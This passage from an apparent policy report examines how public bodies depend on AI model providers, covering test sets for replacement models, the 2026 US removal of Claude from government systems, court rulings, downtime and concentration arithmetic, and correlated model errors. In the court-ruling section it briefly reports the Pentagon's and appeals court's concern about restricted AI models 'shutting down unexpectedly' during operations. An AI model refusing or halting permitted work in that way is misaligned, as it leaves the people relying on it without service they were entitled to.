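An uptime monitor works much like Willison's script. It sends a request every minute and raises an alarm if no reply arrives. It would have caught the suspension within about a minute, but it will pass any model that can return a greeting. According to baeke.info's (2026) summary of Microsoft's migration advice, a replacement model can change the format of its answers or leave out fields without raising error rates.

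The benefits office could catch such changes with a fixed set of test letters. It might take 200 old letters, remove the personal details, and have experienced clerks agree on the right label for each. Every morning, before processing the day's post, the software would send these letters through the same account, prompt and filters as real ones and compare the model's labels with the clerks'. At the prices assumed earlier, this would cost about 30p a day.

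The set needs enough letters of the kinds that matter most. If a new model mislabels one appeal in ten, a set with only ten appeals has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of missing the fault. With 50 appeals, that chance falls to about 0.5%. Rarer faults need a larger set, with about 150 appeals for a 95% chance of catching a model that mislabels one in fifty.

The office should also check accuracy for each category separately. Five mislabelled appeals among 200 letters lower overall accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points, which staff might dismiss as ordinary variation. Models can give slightly different answers to the same letter, so the office should first run the set for a couple of weeks to learn how much the results normally vary.

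Such a set can only detect faults in the kinds of letter it contains. If it has no letters about domestic violence, it won't show that a stricter filter has started blocking them. It also needs updating when the benefit rules change, because the right labels may change.

The same letters would shorten the next migration. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost. An office with a set of labelled letters ready could do this in an afternoon. It should keep its own copy of the letters and labels, because OpenAI announced in June 2026 that Evals, its tool for running such tests, would shut down on 30 November.

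### Why providers keep these powers

Providers have good reasons to want to be able to change or stop a model quickly. If someone finds a way past a filter, the provider needs to close the gap before attackers learn of it, and a long notice period would give them time to find it. OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within a week partly because it didn't need every customer's consent. When a government issues an order with immediate effect, as one did for Fable 5, the provider cannot give customers advance notice.

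Old models also take up scarce computers, because a model's weights have to stay loaded on chips to answer requests promptly. A model with few remaining users can tie up machines needed for a popular one. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones. It has promised to preserve the weights of old models and hopes to make them publicly available again at some point.

Some of these reasons justify short notice better than others. A dangerous flaw may need fixing within the hour, but a provider can plan its computing capacity months ahead. Microsoft sets most retirement dates 18 months in advance, which suggests that long notice is feasible. It names the replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a model chosen earlier might no longer be the best option when customers have to move.

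Some customers can buy more time. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and a model's provider. An office that spends £126 a month on its model is unlikely to get such a deal. A government buying for 200 offices has a better chance if it knows they all use the same model.

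## The removal of Claude from US government systems in 2026

In February 2026 the US government ordered all its agencies to stop using Claude, and then had to find out which systems used it. This was the government's own decision, not the result of a model failing or a provider withdrawing one. It gave its military six months to replace Claude, but the process took about seven. Anthropic challenged the orders in court, so the public record of the replacement is unusually detailed.

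### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By July 2025 Anthropic had clearance to support classified projects and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers still barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

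That autumn, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The Pentagon held that no supplier should have a veto over lawful military operations. Its officials also feared that Claude might stop working during one, and cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of the model in an operation abroad. Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible. It told the Pentagon that it did not object to the operation abroad, and offered to help it switch to another supplier.

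Hegseth set a deadline of 5pm on 27 February, and Anthropic publicly refused the day before.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for those such as the Pentagon. Hegseth bars military contractors from all business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that Anthropic's products are a supply-chain risk, under two laws |
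| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders their removal within 180 days (the California court dates the memo 5 March) |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the February orders and the designation under the first law |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declines to suspend the designation under the second law |
| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic on most of its claims and sets aside the first designation |
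| 2 September | The 180 days run out |
| 25 September | The D.C. Circuit upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 5 October | The BBC reports that the Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, treated the request for a rehearing as undecided on 20 November. He thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

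### Claude inside Maven

The best-known system affected was the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software platform for military intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters in March that it used several prompts and workflows built with Claude. McNamee, citing The Washington Post, writes that Maven used classified data to identify and rank targets in real time during the American campaign in Iran. Scientific American reported that Claude summarised information for the military but could not fire a weapon.

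After Anthropic supplied this copy of Claude to the Pentagon or to a contractor, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The district court found these facts undisputed. Because Anthropic could not shut the model down, the military was able to keep using it in a war while looking for a replacement. A benefits office that calls Claude over the internet does not have this protection.

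To replace Claude, engineers had to remove each integration separately, and the new model had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified system. One expert told Scientific American that installing even Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

Palantir also had to rework the prompts and workflows. Suppose the model lists every location in an intelligence report, and the next step plots them on a map. If the new model writes coordinates in a different format, the map could be empty or, worse, wrong. Engineers would need to test the whole sequence, and analysts would need to learn what kinds of mistakes the new model makes.

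GenAI.mil could not fill the gap because it handled unclassified work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports an official's complaint that the platform had no API access, which other software would need to call its models.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to start replacing Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). On 20 March, a colonel told Rozouvan and Barton that the Marine Corps would not use Claude in Maven, although the corps may never have relied on it (*US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). In early June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's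 Claude*, 2026).

On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, told reporters that Maven had moved to other models "months ago". If that means at least two months, Palantir had finished the move by early July, about four months after the removal order.

Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Both men had reasons to present the change as a success. Maven's users may well have lost nothing, but outsiders cannot check this because neither man gave error rates or a comparison on the same tasks.

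### Still in use after the deadline

Michael also said on 10 September that the move away from Claude on classified systems was "about 90%" complete, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Pentagon's 180-day deadline had passed eight days earlier, so Michael, a Pentagon official, was confirming that the department had missed it.

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had finished removing Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of that report, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, though the dates indicate about five weeks. Two weeks later, Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) described the delay as unexplained. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a detailed account.

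The lawsuits are a less likely cause. The California court's March order did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude and expressly allowed it to switch lawfully to other suppliers. No court suspended the second designation. Security reviews probably account for some of the time, since every replacement on a classified system needed one.

Maven was one of the Pentagon's most prominent uses of Claude, but it was not among the last systems to change. Palantir had a large contract to protect and engineers who knew where Maven used Claude. A smaller system might have had neither, or officials might have discovered late that it used Claude.

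### Civilian agencies and Lockheed Martin

Civilian agencies cut off Claude much faster. On the day of the president's order, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared platform for agencies. It also removed Anthropic from its schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts that agencies buy from. The Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, blocked access immediately. The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week, and the Department of Homeland Security told its staff to set up firewall blocks, according to records in the district court's order.

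An agency can act this quickly when its staff use Claude as a chatbot, but not when the model is part of a larger project. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

A quick shutdown is also poor evidence that an agency knew what depended on Claude. On Monday 2 March, three days after the president's order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that it had no current list of those dependencies.

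Some civilian agencies bought Claude again after the March injunction. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reports that the Federal Communications Commission ordered it through the reseller Carahsoft in May and July. The Department of Energy's top IT official told FedScoop that "everybody wants" Claude.

Fortune (2026) reported that the defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from the ban because it did not depend on any single language-model vendor for any part of its work. Lockheed made this assessment itself within a week of the ban and did not describe any test of its alternatives. If the assessment was right, Lockheed already had the arrangement that the Pentagon spent seven months building. Michael told Vincent that the Pentagon's reliance on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had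 a dispute with Anthropic".

### How the ban reached subcontractors

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, and one reaches much further down the supply chain than the other.

Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code lets the defence secretary exclude a company from supplying national security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. These systems include those used for intelligence or for commanding forces. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, government lawyers said in court that the designation would not apply to a project unless Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on it. They said a contractor could even use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system.

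Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology in general, including technology embedded in other products. Standard contract clauses extend an exclusion to anything a contractor uses to perform the contract, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four trade associations filed. The associations supported Anthropic and their members sell technology to the government, so they had an interest in stressing the burden of an exclusion.

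Suppose a company maintains a logistics system for the army. One of its programmers writes code with Claude, its help desk rents software that uses Claude to summarise calls, and a subcontractor translates manuals with Claude. The company could continue all three uses under the government lawyers' reading of section 3252, because Anthropic is not a formal subcontractor. Under the trade associations' reading of section 4713, it would have to find and replace all three.

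The contract clause requires the company to make a "reasonable inquiry". Federal procurement rules define this as a search for information the company already has and do not require an audit. The company must also put the clause in its subcontracts, so the translation firm would have to make a similar search. Both firms could follow the rules and still miss the help desk's model if the software vendor had never mentioned it.

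The removal order of 6 March gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, and gave contractors 180 days to confirm in writing that they had fully complied. TechNet reports that, in practice, officials demanded action within days or weeks. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant an exemption, and the applicant had to show that no viable alternative existed. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, some of these duties continued after the March injunction because the California court had suspended only the first designation.

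Contractors will find it hard to promise full compliance if Claude helped build their products. The trade associations point out that a contractor often cannot tell whether Claude helped write a particular line of code. They could not determine whether the ban covered code written with Claude's help in products already on sale. They also asked whether a cloud company that hosts Claude among dozens of other models would have to stop offering it to customers with no connection to the government.

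The D.C. Circuit considered whether Hegseth should have used a less drastic measure. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of the opinion, reports that the majority accepted that he had chosen "a clean break" over "a granular inquiry into every possible use of Claude" by each prime contractor. The majority thought such an inquiry would have caused delay, expense and uncertainty.

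This was a legal justification and not a finding about the Pentagon's records, but such an inquiry would probably not be slow and expensive if the Pentagon already had a list of its contractors' uses. The clean break passed the inquiry to contractors, each of which had to search its own products before confirming that it complied.

### Two readings of "supply-chain risk"

The judges disagreed about whether a supplier that openly restricts the use of its product is a supply-chain risk. Under the 2018 law, the risk includes the possibility that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this definition requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

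Anthropic had argued that it has no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old version indefinitely. The majority also took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

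Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded that "manipulate" must mean deliberate and deceptive subversion because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor that honestly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation.

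The California court applied the narrower section 3252, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". It found that Anthropic did not meet that definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the narrower definition, but it rejected the retaliation claim in its own case. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

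The majority's reasoning also applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, which shape their models' behaviour through training too. Replacing Claude with GPT therefore leaves the Pentagon dependent on another company's decisions about the next version. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. With several suppliers, the Pentagon can reject one company's new version or terms and still have a model to use.

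### The NSA and Mythos 5

In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked the loss to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls that month was separate, so lifting those controls would not by itself have restored the access the NSA had lost because of the designation. Public reports do not establish how many NSA teams lost the model, for how long, or what work they had been using it for.

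The NSA had reportedly started using an earlier Mythos model in April, a month after the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products off its systems. Those reports suggest that the list of systems to clear was growing while the Pentagon worked through it, since an inventory taken on 6 March would have missed the NSA's model. The district court cited the government's work with Anthropic on Mythos as a reason to doubt that the government really feared sabotage.

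### Seven months with the old model still running

The Pentagon took 213 days to stop using Claude, from the removal order of 6 March to the report of 5 October, or slightly less if it finished before the announcement. This is the best public evidence of how long a large government organisation needs to replace an embedded model, but the conditions were unusual.

Replacing Claude was easier because it kept working throughout, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, three other companies had models available, and the Pentagon could order its contractors to cooperate. If Claude had instead become unavailable on 6 March, Maven could have been without the functions Claude performed for up to four months, although officials might have approved a replacement sooner in an emergency.

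The Pentagon's task was also harder because it had to replace a model on classified systems during a war, with security reviews that a council's letter sorter would not need. A small office with one simple use of Claude might finish in weeks. TechNet reported that some of its members would need at least six months to replace Claude in their products, which is close to the Pentagon's experience. However, the associations chose their examples to persuade a court.

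The Pentagon has not published the number of systems that used Claude, so outsiders cannot work out the average time per system or how much of the delay came from the hardest cases. Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret because it could refer to systems, users or tasks. If it refers to systems, the remaining tenth could be two out of 20 or 40 out of 400.

Without that number, nobody can say how many of the systems came as a surprise either. The Pentagon presumably relied partly on contractors' written confirmations when it announced that it had stopped using Claude. Those contractors had to search only the information they already held, so a subcontractor's rented software could still be running Claude.

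## Measuring concentration and joint failure

A full list of the systems that used Claude would have let the Pentagon count how many it could lose. An official who knows a little more about each system can also estimate how many hours a year a service will be down, how much a second model provider would help, and which supplier's failure would stop the most services. The arithmetic is simple, but good inputs are scarce, so the worked examples below use illustrative numbers.

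### Downtime along a chain

Suppose the benefits office's letter sorter needs an internet connection that works 99.9% of the time, a vendor's software that works 99.5% of the time, and a model that also works 99.5% of the time. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them are working at a given moment is the product of the three figures:

0.999 × 0.995 × 0.995 ≈ 0.989

The sorter is therefore available 98.9% of the time and down for about 96 hours a year, although no single component is down for more than 44. Downtime grows with the length of the chain, and eight components that are each available 99.5% of the time would give about 344 hours a year, or just over two weeks.

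If outages fall evenly across the day and night, an office open 2,000 hours a year would be affected for only about 22 of the 96 hours of outages. The total also doesn't show how long each outage lasts, which determines whether an office with two clerks can cope.

Availability figures rarely include withdrawals, which can be much longer than outages. Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days in June 2026, roughly ten times the yearly downtime of a component with 99.5% availability.

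### What a second provider adds

If two model providers are each down for a fraction q of the time, and their failures are independent, both are down at once for a fraction q² of the time. With q at 0.5%, that is 0.0025%, or about 13 minutes a year, compared with about 44 hours for one provider alone.

Providers that share a data centre, a network or some other supplier don't fail independently. Reliability engineers often handle this with a "beta-factor" model, which splits each provider's downtime into a fraction b, due to causes that stop both providers, and a remainder due to separate faults. Both providers are then down for this fraction of the time:

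bq + ((1 − b)q)²

The first term covers the shared causes and the second covers separate faults that happen to overlap. If b is 10%, the result is about 0.052%, or 4.6 hours a year, nearly all of it from the first term.

| Share of downtime with a common cause (b) | Two providers both down, per year | Three providers all down, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13 minutes | 4 seconds |
| 1% | 39 minutes | 26 minutes |
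| 10% | 4.6 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 30% | 13.2 hours | 13.1 hours |

The last column assumes that each common cause stops all three providers. If so, an office with two providers and a 10% common-cause share would avoid only about 11 minutes of downtime a year by adding a third, and would do better to find out what the first two have in common.

The formula also assumes that failover always works. If the providers are fully independent but the backup is neglected and the switch to it fails one time in ten, the office is without a model for about 4.6 hours a year, as much downtime as a shared data centre can cause.

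A second model provider also wouldn't make the connection or the vendor's software more reliable. With b at 10%, it would therefore cut the letter sorter's total downtime only from 96 hours to 57.

Status pages are a weak source for q because they describe a provider's products as a whole, and an outage may affect only some of its models. Trout and colleagues write that model providers do not yet have the proven record of low downtime that the major cloud companies have. The Next Web reports that 39% of UK firms had an outage in the past year that began with a large American cloud company, but this survey figure counts firms and can't be converted into hours of downtime. The office's own logs are a better source, since they show what share of its requests got a usable answer. If the office also sends its backup a test request every minute, it can measure joint downtime directly.

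The value of b is harder to estimate because providers seldom fail together. Claude and ChatGPT both had problems for 93 minutes on 3 September 2026. If that was their only overlap in a year, and each was down for 0.5% of the year, b would be about 3%. A stricter estimate of the overlap, 34 minutes, gives just under 1%. One afternoon is very little evidence for either figure, and the overlap may have been a coincidence. An office should probably plan for a higher value, because it may add shared causes of its own, such as a single gateway to both models.

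### Ten vendors and two models

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and American authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Suppose ten departments each buy letter-sorting software from a different vendor. Each vendor has a 10% share, so the index is 10 × 10² = 1,000, which suggests low concentration among suppliers. But if eight of the vendors use one model and two use another, the index for models is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If both models run on the same cloud platform, the index for platforms is 10,000.

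Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. By this measure, the departments have ten suppliers at the vendor layer, about one and a half at the model layer and one at the platform layer. A procurement team that had only the contracts would see only the vendor-layer figure. For comparison, Menlo's figures for American business spending on model APIs give an index of at least 4,067, or about two and a half equal-sized suppliers.

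The result also depends on what the shares measure. If an official weights the ten services by spending, a letter sorter that costs £126 a month hardly counts. Weighting by the number of people served can change which supplier looks most important. If the two services on the less common model handle 90% of all claimants, the index rises to 8,200 and that model becomes the main concern, even though only two departments use it.

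The HHI also does not account for fallbacks. Eight services that could switch to another model within a minute get the same score as eight that would stop working if their model failed.

### Finding the supplier that stops the most services

In a dependency graph, each service, vendor, model, platform and shared system is a node, and an arrow runs from each node to whatever it needs. To include fallbacks, the graph must show whether a node needs two things together (a model and a login system) or either of them (one model or its backup).

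The table describes a hypothetical council with five services. Staff need the council's login system to use any of them, and that system runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud.

| Service | Usual model | Working backup |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits letters | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | None |
| Care notes | Claude on Anthropic's API | None |
| Housing repairs | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | GPT on Azure |
| Parking appeals | GPT on Azure | Claude on Amazon Bedrock |
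| Planning comments | GPT on Azure | None |

To find the most important node, an analyst removes one node at a time and counts the services that can no longer get everything they need. Removing Claude stops two services, although four have some connection to it. Removing either GPT or Bedrock stops one. Removing the login system stops all five, as does removing Azure, which hosts it. An inventory of AI tools would have missed the login system, the council's worst single point of failure.

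The analyst should then remove nodes in pairs. Losing Claude and GPT together stops all five services, so the two backups protect against the failure of one provider but not both. Engineers define a minimal cut set as a set of failures that stops a service when no smaller part of the set would. A single point of failure is a minimal cut set with one member. A computer can test 300 nodes and all 44,850 pairs in seconds. Getting the arrows right is harder, because an untested backup in the graph will make a service look safer than it is.

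A count of services gives a parking appeal the same weight as a care note. In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) proposes a way for financial firms to sort their dependencies. It would also suit a council. Firms rate each AI component by how critical it is and how easily they could manage without it. A component is "substitutable" if another model could take over in acceptable time, "degradable" if the service could fall back on staff or simpler software, and "irreducible" if neither is possible. Critical, irreducible components go in the top tier and get the most attention.

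Shelby also rates each provider across all the services it supports. In one of his examples, one provider's model runs a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and a document checker. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once if the provider failed. Shelby acknowledges that his ratings are based on judgement so far and that he has no numerical score for substitutability. He also points out that a firm can't see how many others rely on the same provider. In government, only a body with every department's graph could find that out.

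### Models that make the same mistake

So far, we have counted a model as failing only when it is down. Two models can also fail together while running, for example by putting the same appeal in the wrong queue. A backup helps less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the main model.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of this problem, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on another. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

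On the first leaderboard, each question has three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same answer a third of the time by chance. The average pair did so 60% of the time. On the second, most questions have nine wrong answers, and the average pair agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company agreed more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more often when both were wrong. The regression for the first leaderboard implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of their joint errors. The same calculation for the second gives about 45%, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

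A model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two. An office that used one as a backup for the other would have had almost exactly the same errors from both suppliers.

Random guessing is a lenient baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. A few answers marked wrong may also be correct because of errors in the answer key. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter baseline that allows for each model's tendency to favour certain answer positions. It compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 science questions. The models still tended to share wrong answers and were confident in them, but one of the main comparisons had only 12 jointly wrong answers and was not statistically significant.

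Legal questions are closer to a benefits office's work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the vote's poor result to shared errors. Weak models outvoting strong ones could also explain some of the gap, so the 87% figure is better evidence of shared errors.

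These are all examination questions, and nobody appears to have published a similar test on a public body's own casework. Suppose the benefits office runs every letter through two models, and a clerk checks only the letters on which they disagree. Each model mislabels 5% of the 4,000 daily letters. If the errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 10 letters a day. With three equally likely wrong labels, they give the same one to about three of those letters. If half of each model's errors fall on the same letters, both are wrong on 100 letters a day. At the 60% agreement rate that Kim and colleagues found, they give 60 of those letters the same wrong label, so no clerk checks them.

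The same problem affects tests of a replacement model. Kim and colleagues used some models to mark others' answers and found that the markers overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company. A marker can't spot an error that it would have made. The office should therefore compare a new model's labels with its clerks' labels rather than with the old model's.

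### Algorithmic monoculture

"Algorithmic monoculture" means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that this can do harm even if the algorithm never breaks down. In their model, two employers rank the same applicants. If each uses its own method, one may spot a good applicant whom the other has underrated, but if they share an algorithm, both miss anyone it underrates. Each employer can have good reason to choose the shared algorithm because it is more accurate than its own method, yet the two together may end up with worse staff.

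Kim and colleagues tested a related prediction by having 20 language models score real CVs against real job descriptions. They simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% overstates how many were wrongly rejected, but it shows that employers using different models can still turn away the same people.

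Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg, who argue that monoculture can be good for applicants on average. About as many people get jobs, and those who receive several offers can choose the one they like best. This argument applies poorly to benefits. If a council, a hardship fund and an appeals office all use models that misread the same phrase in a tenant's letter, the tenant loses three chances of help and no other claimant gains a better choice.

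### What official analyses had to go on

Financial authorities have studied AI concentration more than most parts of government have. The fullest official discussion of the theory is *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the advisory scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors threats to the EU's financial system. The report compares features of AI with five sources of financial crises, such as a lack of substitutes for a critical service. In that comparison, concentration among providers and the use of similar models each contribute to four of the five sources.

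This result comes from reasoning rather than measurement, and the report does not estimate how large any of the risks is. Its main data on banks come from a 2023 questionnaire in which 85 EU banks reported what kinds of AI they used for which tasks. Its figure for ChatGPT's market share, over 60% of subscriptions, comes from a blog post. In a July 2026 warning mainly about cybersecurity, the ESRB itself added the geopolitical concern that the EU was exposed to "strategic dependency" because leading AI providers were concentrated outside it (ESRB, 2026).

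In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, identified concentration among suppliers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of systemic risk, according to Shelby. A few months earlier, the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority had surveyed firms about their suppliers. The three largest cloud providers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, but the three largest model providers made up only 44% of the model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*, a law firm's summary. The 44% is a poor guide to concentration among frontier model providers, because foundation models made up only 17% of the uses of AI in the survey, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

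The two regulators repeated the survey in 2026. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to a Chinese press account (凤凰网, 2026, *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权*). Even if those three had equal shares, the HHI would be at least 2,080. Only 24% of firms said they understood their third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances. About 100 firms completed the survey, and nobody checked their answers.

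These figures measure dependence, not the damage a failure would do. In 2026 the Bank of England told MPs that the Financial Policy Committee believed firms had not yet deployed advanced generative or agentic AI in a way that would present systemic risk.

In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), a group of industry experts that advises the two regulators discusses how a provider's outage could spread through the financial system within minutes, while errors that many firms share could build up gradually and become visible only when someone compares the firms. The group also surveyed its members' professional contacts and found few alternatives for models and computing, though this sample may not represent the industry. European Central Bank research in November 2026 found that firms can share a risk even if they use a provider's AI for different tasks,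 according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). The same would apply to a benefits office and a hospital that both use Claude.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority probably had the strongest evidence, because it can compel companies to hand over data in a market investigation. After a three-year inquiry into cloud computing, it found that AWS and Microsoft had "significant unilateral market power" and that customers rarely switched, according to The Next Web. It settled for voluntary commitments on fees for moving data out and on making services work together. But the inquiry covered cloud competition, so it doesn't show how many public services would stop if a model failed.

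### Do most services have a backup?

Trout and colleagues say that most application developers have a second provider as a backup, and that each provider has several families of models that fail in different ways. A high concentration index would be much less worrying if public services also had second-provider backups.

Trout and colleagues cite no source for either claim, although they do for most of the nearby figures. A few pages later, they say that nobody systematically tracks the share of AI agents that rely on the same three providers. Without that information, it is hard to see how anyone could know what most developers do. They also report that insurers commonly exclude losses from large outages at model providers. Insurers would have less reason to do this if they were confident in their customers' backups, though they may just be cautious about a new market.

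The claim about model families has some support. On 3 September, Anthropic's list of affected models didn't include its smaller ones, and the export-control order in June removed two Claude models while the rest stayed available. A second model from the same provider can therefore help with some outages and with the retirement of a single version. But a second Anthropic model wouldn't have helped American agencies when the president banned all of the company's products. A second model from the same provider also protects less against wrong answers than one from another company, because models from the same company share more errors.

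The published evidence on public bodies' backups is mostly discouraging. GOV.UK Chat's documents name no standby model, and the Pentagon had no model ready to replace Claude. Redbox used models from three companies, but that doesn't show it had a tested failover. Some departments may have good backups that they don't publicise.

Backups for "most" services would also be a low standard. If 60 of 100 services on one model had perfect backups, the other 40 would still stop together when the model failed.

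A government could test whether its services have working backups by taking a random sample, blocking the usual model in a copy of each service, and checking whether the backup handles a day's work correctly. If all 20 services in the sample passed, the government could be 95% confident that no more than about 14% of all its services lacked a working backup. To lower that limit to 5%, it would need a sample of about 60 services with no failures.

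## Fallbacks: substitute models, self-hosting and manual work

A service that stops when testers block its model needs a fallback. The table lists the main kinds, starting with the one that depends most on the usual provider. The switching times are rough estimates that assume the public body has already set up and tested the fallback.

| Fallback | Survives | Does not survive | Cost of keeping it ready | Time to switch |
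|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model on another cloud | Outage at one cloud company | Retirement or withdrawal of the model | Second account and security review | Seconds to minutes |
| Another model from the same provider | Retirement or recall of one version, some outages | Ban on the provider, closed account, fault in the provider's shared systems | Regular tests | Minutes |
| Another provider's model, behind a switching layer | Loss of the usual provider | Failure of the switching layer or a shared cloud, an order covering both providers | Second contract, second set of prompts, perhaps reserved capacity | Seconds to minutes |
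| Open-weight model on government-controlled computers | Retirement or withdrawal by any provider | Failure of those computers, loss of the engineers who run them | Expensive chips that may sit idle | Minutes if the model is loaded, weeks if someone has to buy chips |
| Rule-based software | Loss of every AI model | Failure of the case-management system, letters that the rules don't recognise | Occasional maintenance | Seconds |
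| Trained staff | Loss of every AI model | Long outages, loss of logins and phones | Salaries and practice | Hours |

### Staying with the same provider

Using the same model through a second cloud provider is the least disruptive fallback because the model and the prompt stay the same. On 3 September, an office with accounts on both Anthropic's API and Amazon Bedrock could probably have kept working and received almost identical answers. The idle account costs little, but the second provider has to pass a separate security review, and its version may lack features that the office's software uses.

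Another model from the same provider can substitute when only one version becomes unavailable, as Opus 4.8 could for Fable 5 in June, but not when the provider closes the office's account.

### Switching layers

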